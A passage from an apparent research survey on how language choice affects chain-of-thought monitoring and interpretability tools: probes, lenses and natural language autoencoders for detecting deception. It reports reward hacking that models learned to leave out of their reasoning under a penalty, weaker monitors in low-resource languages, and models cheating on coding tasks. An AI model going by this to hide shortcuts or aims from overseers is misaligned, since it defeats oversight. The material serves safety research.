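Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026), in *GRPO Beyond English*, set the language bonus at half the reward for a correct answer. They chose this after early trials in some low-resource languages, where training collapsed or the models learned mainly to satisfy the format. *LANG* (2026) is the strictest, giving no reward unless the reasoning and the answer are both in the language of the question. Under this rule, a model gains nothing by reasoning in English and translating only the answer. But a model that seldom succeeds in Swahili will receive few rewards to learn from.

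### What does a fixed language cost?

Qi and colleagues measured accuracy with ordinary instructions and with the opening sentence that made models use the requested language. The table shows both values for the two largest models on the AIME competition problems, the MGSM school problems, and a set of difficult science questions (GPQA).

| Model | Test | Reasoning in the requested language | Accuracy |
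|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-32B | AIME | 46% → 98% | 25.5% → 17.0% |
| R1-Distill-32B | GPQA | 42% → 97% | 40.3% → 33.4% |
| R1-Distill-32B | MGSM | 94% → 99% | 70.2% → 71.7% |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | AIME | 33% → 96% | 44.8% → 29.6% |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | GPQA | 33% → 95% | 53.6% → 39.8% |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | MGSM | 83% → 99% | 75.4% → 71.9% |

On the hard questions, the models lost between a sixth and a third of their correct answers. These averages appear to cover every combination of question language and reasoning language, including ones few users would want, such as Telugu questions with reasoning in Thai. They may be a poor estimate of how much accuracy a user loses by asking for reasoning in the question's language.

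Zhao and colleagues kept the two languages the same and found a smaller and less regular effect. On general-knowledge questions, the opening sentence raised the share of R1-Distill-Llama-70B's reasoning sentences written in Bengali from 1% to 91%, and its accuracy rose from 51% to 62%. In Yoruba, accuracy fell from 40% to 36%. Averaging their figures for the 14 non-English languages gives an accuracy of 67.5% without the opening sentence and 70.2% with it. They emphasise the losses, which were common in the smaller models and in Yoruba, but results from their largest model show that fixing the language need not lower accuracy. Knowledge questions require fewer steps than competition mathematics, so a model has fewer chances to make a mistake in an unfamiliar language.

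Neither experiment gave the models much practice in the required language. When Qi and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 100 or 250 worked solutions in Japanese, Thai or Telugu, it used the language more reliably but still lost accuracy. In a much larger experiment, Dobler and colleagues trained nine models from the Qwen, Gemma and SmolLM families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on puzzles and problems in 11 languages. They compared a bonus for reasoning in English with a bonus for reasoning in the language of the prompt.

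English still scored higher, but its average advantage on the languages used in training was only 1.3 to 4.1 points, depending on the model. The advantage was small for French, Chinese, Japanese and German and much larger for Bengali, Telugu and Swahili. The smallest Gemma model also lost more than ten points on easy mathematics in several languages.

These averages leave out some of the hardest cases, as a model that could not reason in Swahili at all would be. Dobler and colleagues used the prompt-language bonus only where a model already reasoned in that language at least 2.5% of the time, because training cannot reward behaviour that never occurs. They also compared the two bonuses only where both had controlled the language.

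When models trained in a single language with the prompt-language bonus were given prompts in a language outside that training, they reasoned in their training language 51% of the time, in the language of the prompt 35% of the time and in English 9% of the time. A model trained in Bengali could therefore reason in Bengali about an Italian question, which might suit neither the user nor the monitor. Models trained on all 11 languages consistently reasoned in the language of the prompt, even when it was not one of the 11.

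Training also removed the drop in scores in *MET* (2026), a study of moral reasoning. When the researchers only changed the prompt, requiring a model to reason in the user's language lowered its average score by 2.17 points. After training, the same requirement came with a gain of 2.02 points, although that gain includes whatever the model learned about the task. Together with the results of Dobler and colleagues, this suggests that much of the accuracy loss in the 2025 experiments occurred because the models had not been trained to reason in the required language. Most of the models in these studies are small by current standards, so the results do not show how much accuracy the strongest models would lose if required to reason in a fixed language.

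### Does the answer depend on the written reasoning?

An overseer gains little from reading a model's chain of thought in any language if the model's answer doesn't depend on it. Zhao and colleagues used the MGSM problems to test whether it does, by changing a number in the last sentence of the reasoning and asking the model for the answer. The table shows how often the model gave the inserted wrong number as its answer.

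| Model | English | German | Chinese | Thai | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 56% | 57% | 71% | 59% | 53% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 12% | 43% | 59% | 61% | 60% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 52% | 48% | 63% | 44% | 33% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 24% | 26% | 7% | 56% | 53% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% | 4% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that models rely more on their written reasoning in languages other than English, and that larger models rely on it less. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B fits this conclusion well, but in the smaller models English is in the middle of the range, and the 70-billion-parameter model followed the wrong number least often in Chinese.

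A model that resists the wrong number may also be reasoning faithfully. If the earlier steps are intact, it can notice that the last line contradicts them and give the answer they imply. Qwen3-32B seems to have done something like this. In English, it lost 25% of its correct answers when the wrong number was inserted, but 86% when the last third of the reasoning was removed. So it relied heavily on what it had written but gave little weight to one altered number. Zhao and colleagues suspect that it had seen the problems in training, but a model that had memorised the answers should also have answered correctly after the removal. The larger models may just be better at detecting errors in English than in Thai or Swahili.

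Swapping whole chains of thought between languages gives clearer evidence that the text affects the answer. Zhao and colleagues took a model's reasoning about a problem in one language and inserted it after the same problem in another. A 14-billion-parameter model answered 87% of the Telugu problems correctly when given Chinese reasoning, but only 40% of the Chinese problems when given Telugu reasoning. The model could evidently use text in another language, and flawed reasoning led it to wrong answers even when the question was in a language it handled well. Part of this effect comes from the model copying the answer, which a complete chain usually contains.

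To explain differences between languages, Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose in *The Reliance Hypothesis* that a model relies on its written reasoning when it can't recall the answer, which happens more often in languages it knows less about. The language should therefore matter for questions of fact but not for mathematics and logic, where a model has to work out the answer in any language.

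They tested four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on 1,347 multiple-choice questions in eight languages. In one experiment, they replaced a single word of the reasoning with its opposite, such as "from" with "to", and measured how far the model's confidence in its original answer fell:

$$\Delta \log p = \log P(a \mid x, c) - \log P(a \mid x, c')$$

Here $x$ is the question, $a$ the original answer, $c$ the original reasoning and $c'$ the altered version. If the answer's probability falls from 90% to 30%, the result is $\log 3 \approx 1.1$.

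On factual questions, the altered word had a measurable effect on 4% of answers in English and 35% in Yoruba. A relative fall of only about 1% in the answer's probability counted as measurable. Among factual questions with usable responses in both languages, the altered word changed only the Yoruba answer 80 times and only the English answer 9 times. The imbalance was much smaller for mathematics and logic, where the counts were 73 and 40.

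The comparison between factual and logic questions is the strongest part of the study. The imbalance was much larger for factual questions. The many differences between Yoruba and English can't easily explain this, and neither can the possibility that a model that reads Yoruba poorly might be thrown off by any odd word, because both should affect logic questions too.

On the factual questions, models relied more on their written reasoning in languages where they were less confident on average, with a correlation of −0.97 across the eight languages. Within a language, the correlation between confidence and reliance was −0.01, so an overseer couldn't use low confidence in an answer as a sign that the model had depended on its written reasoning for that question.

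The results for low-resource languages are fragile. The models produced usable reasoning and answers for 97% of the English questions but only 35% of the Yoruba ones, and the remaining questions might have given different results. Swahili and Yoruba also account for most of the range in the amount of training data. When Resck and colleagues restricted the analysis to cleaner subsets, the difference between factual and reasoning questions shrank to between a quarter and slightly more than half of its original size, and in the strictest subsets it was no longer statistically significant. The results also depended on how they altered the reasoning. When they kept only the first third, the models' reliance on the reasoning did not rise significantly for factual questions as training data became scarcer, and it fell for mathematics and logic questions.

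Resck and colleagues suggest that monitoring may be most informative in low-resource languages, where researchers have checked it least. That would follow if all that mattered were whether the model's answer depends on its written reasoning. But an answer can depend on every written step while the text leaves out why the model took those steps. To detect omissions, researchers add a hint to the question, such as a note that an expert favours option B, and check whether the model changes its answer without mentioning the hint. This test is closer to what an overseer needs to know, because a model with a harmful aim could write out a calculation it really uses without stating the aim.

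Timing limits all of these tests, because a model may reach its answer before it finishes writing its reasoning. The early answers in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* suggest that on easy mathematics, part of the written reasoning may come too late to affect the answer. Written reasoning is more useful to a monitor on hard problems.

### Can monitors read the reasoning?

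Few researchers have directly tested how well monitors detect misbehaviour in non-English or mixed-language reasoning. Most of the work above measures whether a model uses its written reasoning rather than whether a monitor understands it.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) gives reasoning a legibility score of zero if it leaves the language of the prompt, even for English reasoning about a Chinese question. The researchers argue that a monitor should flag an unexpected switch as an anomaly, but they acknowledge that this may not suit translation tasks or models that mainly reason in a particular language. By this rule, nearly all of R1-Distill-32B's reasoning about the French competition problems would score zero, although most monitors could easily read its English. The score is useful for detecting a change in a model's habits, but it is weak evidence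 of whether a monitor would catch a problem.

Automated monitors could be less strict in some languages, though the evidence is indirect. Resck and colleagues cite research in which language models used as graders scored text in lower-resource languages more generously. A monitor with the same tendency might overlook a suspicious passage in Swahili that it would have flagged in English. Grading the quality of text is a different task from detecting deception, so the size of any such effect is uncertain.

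A direct test would have to separate how well the monitor reads each language from what the text contains. Researchers could have professionals translate English reasoning with known misbehaviour into several languages, then compare how much of it the monitor detects in each language at the same false-alarm rate. Because the content would be the same, any difference would come from the monitor's reading ability. Running the monitor on reasoning that a model wrote in each language would then show the combined effect of reading ability and any differences in what the model discloses.

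### Does a language reward also change the content?

Developers have reason to be careful about rewarding or penalising written reasoning, because a model may learn to change what it writes without changing what it does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the reasoning as well. The details are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The training run was small and did not contribute to any released model.

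During training, terms related to reward hacking (earning a reward by a shortcut instead of doing the task) became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of it in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of hacks the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed about the same, so the penalty probably caused the decline.

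Google's penalty discouraged particular content, whereas a language reward pays the same for an honest plan in French as for a dishonest one. It therefore gives a model no direct reason to hide anything. It could still affect content indirectly, because reinforcement learning strengthens or weakens whole solutions. R1's training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), generates a group of solutions to each problem and compares their rewards:

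$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes solution $i$ more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose that all four solutions in a group are correct and earn 1 point each. Two are entirely in Chinese and two contain 5% English words, so with the language reward the totals are 2, 2, 1.95 and 1.95. The mean is 1.975 and the standard deviation is 0.025, so the values of $A_i$ are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Two correct and two wrong solutions, all in Chinese, would earn 2, 2, 1 and 1 and produce the same values of $A_i$. On problems that a model always solves, a few English words can therefore lower a solution's $A_i$ as much as a wrong answer does on other problems.

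Rewarding a model for reasoning in one language matters for oversight if the English passages differ in content from the rest. In Li and colleagues' examples, QwQ-32B-Preview switched to English for remarks such as "wait a minute" before checking a result, and when it suspected a mistake. A reward for pure Chinese would give solutions with these English remarks a lower score. The model might learn to make the remarks in Chinese, which would be harmless, or it might make fewer of them, and the overseer would see fewer signs of doubt. DeepSeek's comparison can't distinguish these outcomes, because it measured only language consistency and test scores. Researchers could train two copies of a model, one with the language reward and one without, and compare how often each mentions the shortcuts it takes.

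R1's training also put more direct pressure on the content of its reasoning. DeepSeek's safety reward judged the reasoning as well as the final summary, while its helpfulness reward judged only the summary, to interfere less with the reasoning. The safety reward is closer to the Google case than the language reward is, because a model can raise its safety score by leaving a harmful thought out of its written reasoning.

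### English, the user's language or a mixture

Requiring models to reason in English gives the best average accuracy in most of these experiments, and English is the language in which researchers have tested monitors most. The main weakness is that the model may misunderstand a question written in another language. *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (2025) found that models generally reason better in English than in the language of the question, but sometimes make translation mistakes that they would probably have avoided by working in the original language. A monitor that has both a Swahili question and the English reasoning may be able to catch such a mistake by checking whether they describe the same problem. A user who can't read English would need a translation of the reasoning to do the same.

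Reasoning in the user's language lets the user check the steps directly, which is valuable when a doctor or an engineer has to decide whether to trust an answer. With enough training, it seems to reduce accuracy only slightly in languages such as French, German and Chinese. The loss is larger in Swahili or Telugu, and automated monitors may also be weaker in those languages. Even if answers depend more on the written reasoning, as Resck and colleagues found for factual questions, that would only partly make up for a monitor that misreads the text.

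A developer could also let the model mix languages freely, then translate its reasoning for the monitor. The developer then doesn't have to reward the model for using a particular language, and the model keeps any benefit from mixing. But translation adds a step and may introduce errors. When Zhao and colleagues machine-translated Swahili and Telugu reasoning into English and gave it back to a model, the model usually answered more accurately than with the original text, so the translation must have preserved most of the useful steps. However, numbers and equations are easy to translate, while a hint of deception may depend on exact wording that a fluent translation could smooth away. The monitor should therefore receive the original as well.

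For low-resource languages, current evidence best supports reasoning in English with a translation for the user, provided that the monitor also sees the original question. For widely used languages, the difference in accuracy is small enough that developers can choose based on the user's needs. If they use a language reward, they should check whether the model's reasoning mentions doubts and shortcuts as often as before.

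## Do feature labels, probes and activation readers work across languages?

A model's written reasoning in any language can omit a doubt or a shortcut, so auditors also look for signs of these in the model's hidden states. Most of their tools depend on English, because researchers built them from English text or because they return English words.

### How a feature gets its label

Auditors often start with a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, the set of features it has learned from a large collection of texts. They label a feature by collecting the passages that activate it most strongly and having a person or a language model describe what those passages have in common. If a feature labelled "concealing a mistake" activates while a model reports on its work, the auditor counts this as evidence of concealment.

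Language can distort each of these steps. When the collection is mostly English, a feature for a distinction that occurs only in Swahili improves the autoencoder's overall performance very little. If 95% of the texts are English and a feature responds equally strongly in every language, about 19 of its top 20 passages will be English, and the labeller will describe English usage. The wording of the label can also lose information. For example, the label "you" would hide the fact that a feature responds to the informal Spanish *tú* but not the formal *usted*.

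Checking a feature's label against examples can reveal errors in a language only if the examples include that language. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), a method for generating labels, includes a prompt for a language model to judge whether a proposed explanation matches each of a set of text snippets, with the activated words marked. If all the snippets are in English, a label that fits them but fails in Swahili will still pass.

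### A label that is too broad in Swahili

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a feature measures how strongly a hidden state encodes misreporting and stays at zero unless the measurement exceeds 3. Hidden states from English text align fully with the feature's direction, while those from Swahili text align only half as well.

| What the model is doing | Strength of the concept | Activation in English | Activation in Swahili |
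|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out a failed test | 4 | 4 | 0 (the measurement is 2) |
| Inventing a test result | 8 | 8 | 4 |

A labeller who saw the English passages would reasonably label the feature "misreporting test results". In Swahili the feature responds only to invented results, so that label is too broad. If Swahili states aligned with the feature only 30% as well as English states, the measurements would be 1.2 and 2.4, and the feature would not activate in either case.

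The difference changes what an auditor should conclude when the feature is inactive. Suppose that 10% of reports are misleading, and that the feature is active in 80% of misleading English reports and 4% of honest ones. When it is inactive, the chance that an English report is misleading falls from 10% to about 2%. If the feature is active in only 30% of misleading Swahili reports, and still in 4% of honest ones, the chance falls only to about 7.5%. An auditor who applied the English figures to Swahili would underestimate the chance by more than a factor of three.

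An easy first test of a feature's label is to translate the passages that activate the feature into another language, such as Swahili. If the feature doesn't activate on the translation, either the label doesn't carry over or the translation lost something. It also helps to test passages by native Swahili speakers, because translated text may keep English phrasing that ordinary Swahili lacks.

### How far do features and probes carry over?

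Some of the grammatical features that Brinkmann and colleagues studied were shared across languages, as were many features in Claude 3.5 Haiku's middle layers. This gives some reason to expect English labels to work in other languages. But the misreporting feature above would also count as shared, since it is active in both languages, even though it misses omissions in Swahili. Counting shared features therefore can't replace checking the particular feature an auditor relies on. Grammatical features may also carry over better or worse than features for deception.

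Researchers can fit a linear probe without a feature dictionary. They collect hidden states $h$ from, say, honest and deceptive answers, and fit a direction $w$ and a threshold $b$ so that $w \cdot h$ is usually above $b$ when the answer is deceptive. A probe fitted in English can fail in another language because the direction that separates deceptive from honest answers is different or because the threshold is wrong.

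How much a change of direction matters depends on how well the probe worked to begin with. Let $d$ be the distance between the honest and deceptive averages, in standard deviations, and let $c$ be the cosine similarity between the English direction and the one that best separates the two groups in the other language. If the groups are equally common, $d$ is the same in both languages and the states vary equally in all directions, the English probe's accuracy with the best possible threshold is

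$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi\left(\frac{c\,d}{2}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $d = 3$, the probe is right 93.3% of the time in English. Yoo and colleagues measured similarities for a different property, the direction that separates Qwen3-32B's assistant behaviour from role-play. If a deception direction varied across languages to the same extent, the English probe would do about as well in Spanish but much worse in Swahili.

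| Language | Measured similarity of the assistant direction | Implied accuracy of an English probe |
|---|---|---|
| English, extracted a second time | 0.969 | 92.7% |
| Spanish | 0.911 | 91.4% |
| Swahili | 0.378 | 71.5% |

The last column is a calculation, not a test of a deception probe. Deception may be either more or less consistent across languages than the assistant persona. The low similarity for Swahili could also be partly due to a noisy estimate, if the model role-played less convincingly in Swahili.

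A probe's threshold can fail in another language even if its direction carries over perfectly. Hidden states have different averages in different languages, and this difference can raise or lower every score in a language. Suppose that in English, honest answers score 0 on average and deceptive ones score 3, with a standard deviation of 1 and a threshold of 1.5. The probe would then flag half of the honest answers in a language that adds 1.5 to every score, and miss half of the deceptive ones in a language that subtracts 1.5. Moving the threshold by the same amount as the scores restores the original accuracy, and an auditor can estimate that shift from honest text in the language alone.

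A study of transfer should therefore report two results for each language, one with the English threshold and one with a threshold set for that language. If only the first score is low, the English probe needs only recalibration. If both are low, it needs training examples in the new language.

### How the Jacobian lens works

Labels and probes require researchers to choose examples. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, which instead links directions in the hidden states to words in the model's vocabulary. This method refines the logit lens by including the average effect of the later layers.

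To estimate this effect, the researchers ask how a tiny change to the hidden state at layer $j$ and position $i$ would alter the final hidden state at that position and every later one. The answer is a matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian. It depends on the text, so they average it over positions and over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens:

$$J_j = \mathbb{E}_{\text{text},\, i,\, i' \ge i}\left[\frac{\partial h_{i'}^{(m)}}{\partial h_i^{(j)}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h) = \text{softmax}\bigl(W_U\, \text{norm}(J_j h)\bigr)$$

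Here $m$ is the last layer, $W_U$ is the unembedding and "norm" is the model's final rescaling. If $J_j$ were the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, this would be the logit lens. The result is a ranked list of tokens that the hidden state makes the model more likely to write, now or later, on average across many contexts.

The correction matters most in earlier layers. *J-Space* (2026), a walk-through of the method with the 34-layer Gemma 3 4B, uses a prompt that describes an animal that spins webs without naming it. The Jacobian lens ranks "spiders" first in layers 22–24, while the logit lens shows "spider" only after layer 26. Anthropic also tested how reliably each lens recovered a concept that a model needed but did not write. The Jacobian lens did better than the logit lens on all six sets of prompts, by a substantial margin on the multilingual set. The tuned lens tended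 to show the Chinese answer without first showing the English "big", as we would expect from its training target.

The basic lens can identify only concepts whose names are single tokens. In a scenario where a model could blackmail an executive, the lens returned the fragment "black", and for photosynthesis it returned "phot". This limit favours English, because tokenizers split words in most other languages more often. A Swahili concept with no single-token name may appear as an English approximation, as scattered fragments, or not at all.

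Anthropic's researchers tried to get around this with a "template lens". For each of about 12,700 common words, Claude wrote passages that would naturally continue with the word, and the researchers averaged the hidden states at the ends of the passages. They then corrected for what all the passages had in common, which left one vector per word, regardless of how many tokens it had. The same procedure could produce vectors for Swahili words, but someone would have to choose the words in advance. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) describes another extension, which derives a direction from the text of a candidate phrase and compares it with the hidden state.

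### What does an English word mean on a Chinese prompt?

When Anthropic asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Chinese for the opposite of 小 ("small"), the lens returned "big" and "bigger" in the middle layers as well as the Chinese answer, 大. The researchers then swapped the state's components along the "big" and "bigger" directions with those along "long" and "longer", leaving everything else unchanged, and the model answered 长 ("long"). The directions labeled with English words evidently affect the Chinese answer.

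The paper takes this as a sign that the model in some sense "thinks in English" in its middle layers. But, as with Wu and colleagues' colour swaps, the concept may lie close to the English word. The lens sometimes returns Chinese on English material too. When Claude Opus 4.5 read fabricated search results in an English conversation, the lens's output included "fake", "fraud" and a Chinese character meaning "fake". This probably doesn't mean the model was translating the results into Chinese. A shared concept that lies close to words in several languages would explain both cases.

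The texts used to compute the average are another source of English. Suppose that the same hidden state encodes FLOWER, and that its effect on the next word depends on the language of the surrounding text. In an English passage, a unit of FLOWER raises the score of "flower" by 4 and that of 花 by 0.5. In a Chinese passage, it raises them by 1 and 4. The Jacobian lens averages these invented effects:

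| Texts used to fit the lens | Effect on "flower" | Effect on 花 |
|---|---|---|
| All English | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| 90% English, 10% Chinese | 3.7 | 0.85 |
| Half English, half Chinese | 2.5 | 2.25 |
| All Chinese | 1.0 | 4.0 |

A lens fitted mainly on English will return "flower" even if the model is reading Chinese and is about to write 花.

*Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) shows that, in real models, a lens's output can depend on the language of the texts used to fit it. The researchers fitted one lens on 100 English web texts and another on 100 Chinese ones, then applied both to the same hidden states from 80 prompts. In Ministral-3-8B, the two lenses ranked different tokens first on 64–100% of the prompts, depending on the layer. Two lenses fitted on separate samples of the same language disagreed on only 1–10%, so the choice of texts within a language explains little of the difference. In a Qwen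 model, the English and Chinese lenses disagreed on 51–80%.

The top tokens often differed in language too. On 39 of the 80 Qwen prompts, the English lens returned a token in Latin script and the Chinese lens returned one in Chinese. This split did not occur for digits and proper nouns where the expected token was the same in both languages. It also became less common with 300 fitting texts, so Anthropic's lens, fitted on 1,000 passages, may be less sensitive to the language of those passages. Anthropic describes them as resembling pretraining data but does not give their mix of languages.

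Many users will probably fit the lens on English text. *U-Space* (2026), a study of uncertainty in language models, computed a lens for Magistral from 100 passages of WikiText-103, a collection of English Wikipedia articles. That is reasonable for English prompts, but it makes the lens poor evidence about the language of Magistral's hidden states. An auditor working in Chinese could fit a second lens on Chinese text and see which concepts appear in both lists. Repeating the antonym swap with directions from the Chinese lens would also show whether the English labels matter. If exchanging 大 for 长 in the same layers worked equally well, the English labels would probably be incidental.

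A language's name in a lens reading can also be misleading. Anthropic gave Claude eight passages without naming their languages, including one in Spanish, and swapped the lens direction for each passage's language with that of another language. When "Spanish" was swapped for "French", Claude said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez as an author who wrote in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to. The direction controls what Claude reports and infers about the language, while something else keeps the text in Spanish. An auditor therefore shouldn't treat "Spanish" in a lens reading as the signal that selects the output language.

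### Using the lens to find deception

The lens can help correct a label based on misleading examples. One feature in Claude was most active on technical prose about subjects such as neutron capture and the Hubble constant, so a labeller might have called it "technical exposition". When the researchers applied the lens to the feature's direction, the top words included "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious", along with a Chinese word for danger. The passages included hoax and April Fools' papers. When the researchers suppressed the feature in the blackmail scenario, the model remarked that it was in a test in 10 of 50 responses, down from 28. The lens's top words were a better guide to the feature than its top passages, and the same might be true for a feature whose top passages are all in one language.

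Such corrections are possible for only a minority of features. After the researchers set aside features that simply promote the next word, at most about 15% of the dictionary pointed clearly towards a few tokens. Yoo and colleagues similarly apply the lens to their persona directions, ranking tokens by how well they line up with each direction. If they used a single lens fitted on English for both the Swahili and the English direction, the lens could account for some of the difference between the two word lists.

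Fixed lists of English words are another weakness. To detect deceptive intent in models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, Anthropic counted how often "fake", "trick", "fraud", "secretly", "hidden" and their variants appeared among the top ten tokens. The count clearly separated these models from an ordinary one on 40 coding prompts. But it would have missed the Chinese character for "fake" that appeared in the conversation about search results. A monitor could add translations to the list, but it would still need a separate false-alarm rate for each language.

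In any language, a word's absence from the lens's top-ranked words is weak evidence that the model isn't representing the concept. Past-tense sentences raised the score of a probe for tense by about six standard deviations, while "past" stayed far down the lens's ranking. The researchers had removed the directions most visible to the lens from this probe, so the probe was detecting information in the hidden state that the lens did not show. For the same reason, a probe for deception could detect a signal that never appears as a word in the lens's output.

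### Natural language autoencoders

A ranked list of tokens doesn't explain how the concepts are related. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe hidden states in whole sentences. Their method, which Anthropic published in May 2026, uses two modified copies of the model. The verbalizer $V$ receives a hidden state in place of a word and writes a description. The reconstructor $R$ reads only the description and tries to reproduce the hidden state. Training minimises the error

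$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - R(V(h)) \rVert^2\right]$$

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that these autoencoders use English text instead of a learned dictionary, so nobody has to label the features afterwards. If the text leaves out something important about the model's state, the reconstruction of that state should be worse.

The formula doesn't require English, or even readable text. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started with plain copies of the model, the verbalizer wrote nonsense, so they first trained both parts on text summaries by Claude Opus 4.5. The verbalizer kept the summaries' style of short paragraphs with topic headings through the rest of its training, which also penalized it for moving too far from its starting point. In early experiments without the summaries, some runs produced garbled text even as the reconstruction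 improved. The readable English therefore comes from how the researchers set up the verbalizer and is not evidence that the hidden state was in English.

One of their checks supports this. They translated the descriptions into French to test for a hidden code, and the reconstruction from the French text was only slightly worse. If $R(z_{\text{English}}) \approx R(z_{\text{French}})$, the two descriptions have nearly the same error whatever the language of the original state, so the reconstruction check can't determine whether a model was thinking in English. Training a second verbalizer from Chinese summaries would test this further. If it described the same states in Chinese and the reconstruction was just as good, that would show that the state doesn't determine the language of the description.

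The check can still reward a description for naming the language of the input. Hidden states for Swahili text differ from those for its English translation. The reconstructor receives only the description, and the final step of the reconstruction is the same for every description, so it has to produce the Swahili hidden states from words such as "a Swahili news report".

### Can English descriptions reveal other languages?

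Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, a user wrote about drinking vodka at 3 a.m. while their mother slept in the next room, and the model replied in Russian. Descriptions of the model's activations referred to Russian before "vodka" appeared. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still replied in Russian.

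Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined five such conversations, in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. The descriptions mentioned the new language well before the switch and rarely mentioned other foreign languages, so the verbalizer was not naming languages at random. The researchers therefore suspected that the training data contained faulty examples, with the prompt translated into English but the answer left in the original language. They later found such examples.

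The Jacobian lens missed part of this. When an automated auditor used it on the Russian case, no specifically Russian tokens appeared before "vodka". That auditor scored 6.0 out of 10, while one that used the descriptions scored 9.9. The comparison is biased towards the descriptions, because they had supplied the answers that counted as correct. But the faulty training data independently supports the broader finding that the model had inferred a native language from an English prompt.

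*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a more controlled test, using English essays by people with nine different native languages. The verbalizer was trained on Qwen3-8B's hidden states from FineWeb, a collection of English web pages. The researchers gave Qwen3-8B either an essay or the verbalizer's descriptions of four to eight hidden states from that essay, then asked it to name attributes such as the writer's native language. The descriptions led to more accurate answers for almost all of the 32 phrasings of the request. English descriptions can evidently contain information about other languages that the model doesn't report when it reads the text. But all the essays were in English, so the result doesn't show how well the verbalizer works when the model reads Swahili.

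A verbalizer might also guess the surrounding text and describe that instead of the hidden state. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests this with versions of a model that had each learned to hint at a different secret word without saying it. Given identical text, the verbalizer produced different answers for three versions, which it could not have done from the text alone. Researchers could extend this test to other languages by giving the three versions the same Swahili prompt and checking whether the verbalizer still named each secret word.

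### Reconstruction does not verify each claim

A description can reconstruct the hidden state well and still contain false statements. For a passage about Korean history, the verbalizer named a historical source that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time and found that removing true claims harmed the reconstruction more on average than removing false ones, but the difference was too noisy to verify individual claims. Removing a false claim on a related subject also did more harm than removing a false claim on an unrelated one. A false detail can therefore improve the reconstruction if its subject is close to that of the passage.

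*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) gives a version of the score that helps to show how this could affect claims about language. It compares the cosine similarity between the reconstruction $\hat{h}$ and the original with the average similarity to unrelated hidden states, called the floor:

$$\tilde{r} = \frac{\cos(\hat{h}, h) - \text{floor}}{1 - \text{floor}}$$

Suppose the floor is 0.70 and the model is reading Ukrainian. A description with the correct language might reach a cosine of 0.95, and one with "Russian" instead might reach 0.94, because the two languages have similar hidden states. The scores would be 0.83 and 0.80. These numbers are invented, but they show how an auditor could get a high score from a description with the wrong language.

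A high score can also come from the verbalizer and the reconstructor adapting to each other. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* compares the usual reconstructor with an independent one, and judges each claim separately. If the score drops sharply with the independent reconstructor, the description probably depends on conventions that only the original pair learned. Even if the score stays high, the description could still be wrong about Ukrainian, because both reconstructors might confuse it with Russian.

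Picking out the right hidden state is also easier than describing it correctly. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses a similar system by Chalnev, whose descriptions identified the right hidden state among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear probes were better at classifying the same states. A probe tested in Swahili is therefore probably better for a question with a fixed set of answers, such as whether a Swahili response is deceptive. The descriptions are more useful when an auditor doesn't yet know what to ask, as with the unexpected Russian replies.

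Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than specific details, and that claims were more often true when they recurred at several nearby tokens. But checking for repetition may not reveal that the descriptions consistently confuse related languages. If the descriptions keep mentioning Russian, an auditor can give the model matched Russian and Ukrainian passages and check whether the descriptions distinguish between them.

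## Does safety training in English carry over to other languages?

Concepts shared across languages are the main reason to expect safety training in English to carry over. If English training links the concept of poisoning someone to a refusal, the model should also refuse a Swahili request that activates the same concept, even if it never saw a refusal in Swahili.

This can fail at several steps. The model may misread the Swahili and not recognise the request as harmful. It may recognise the harm too faintly to set off a refusal. Or English training may have linked refusals to English wording and hardly to the concept at all. Leaving aside accidental refusals,

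$$P(\text{refusal}) = P(\text{harm recognised}) \times P(\text{refusal} \mid \text{harm recognised})$$

A model that refuses 40% of harmful Swahili requests may recognise only 40% of them as harmful and refuse all of those, or it may recognise them all and still answer the other 60%. In the first case it needs more Swahili training text of all kinds, and in the second it needs safety examples in Swahili.

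### An early success with toxic text

The best early evidence for transfer concerned toxic text rather than refusals. In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) trained six older models to prefer a non-toxic continuation over a toxic one for each of 24,576 English prompts. They then gave the models toxic prompts in 17 languages and sampled 25 continuations of each. The table shows the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic, averaged over the languages.

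| Model | Before English training | After |
|---|---|---|
| mGPT (1.3B) | 46.8% | 3.9% |
| BLOOM (1.7B) | 45.6% | 6.3% |
| BLOOM (7.1B) | 49.2% | 14.5% |
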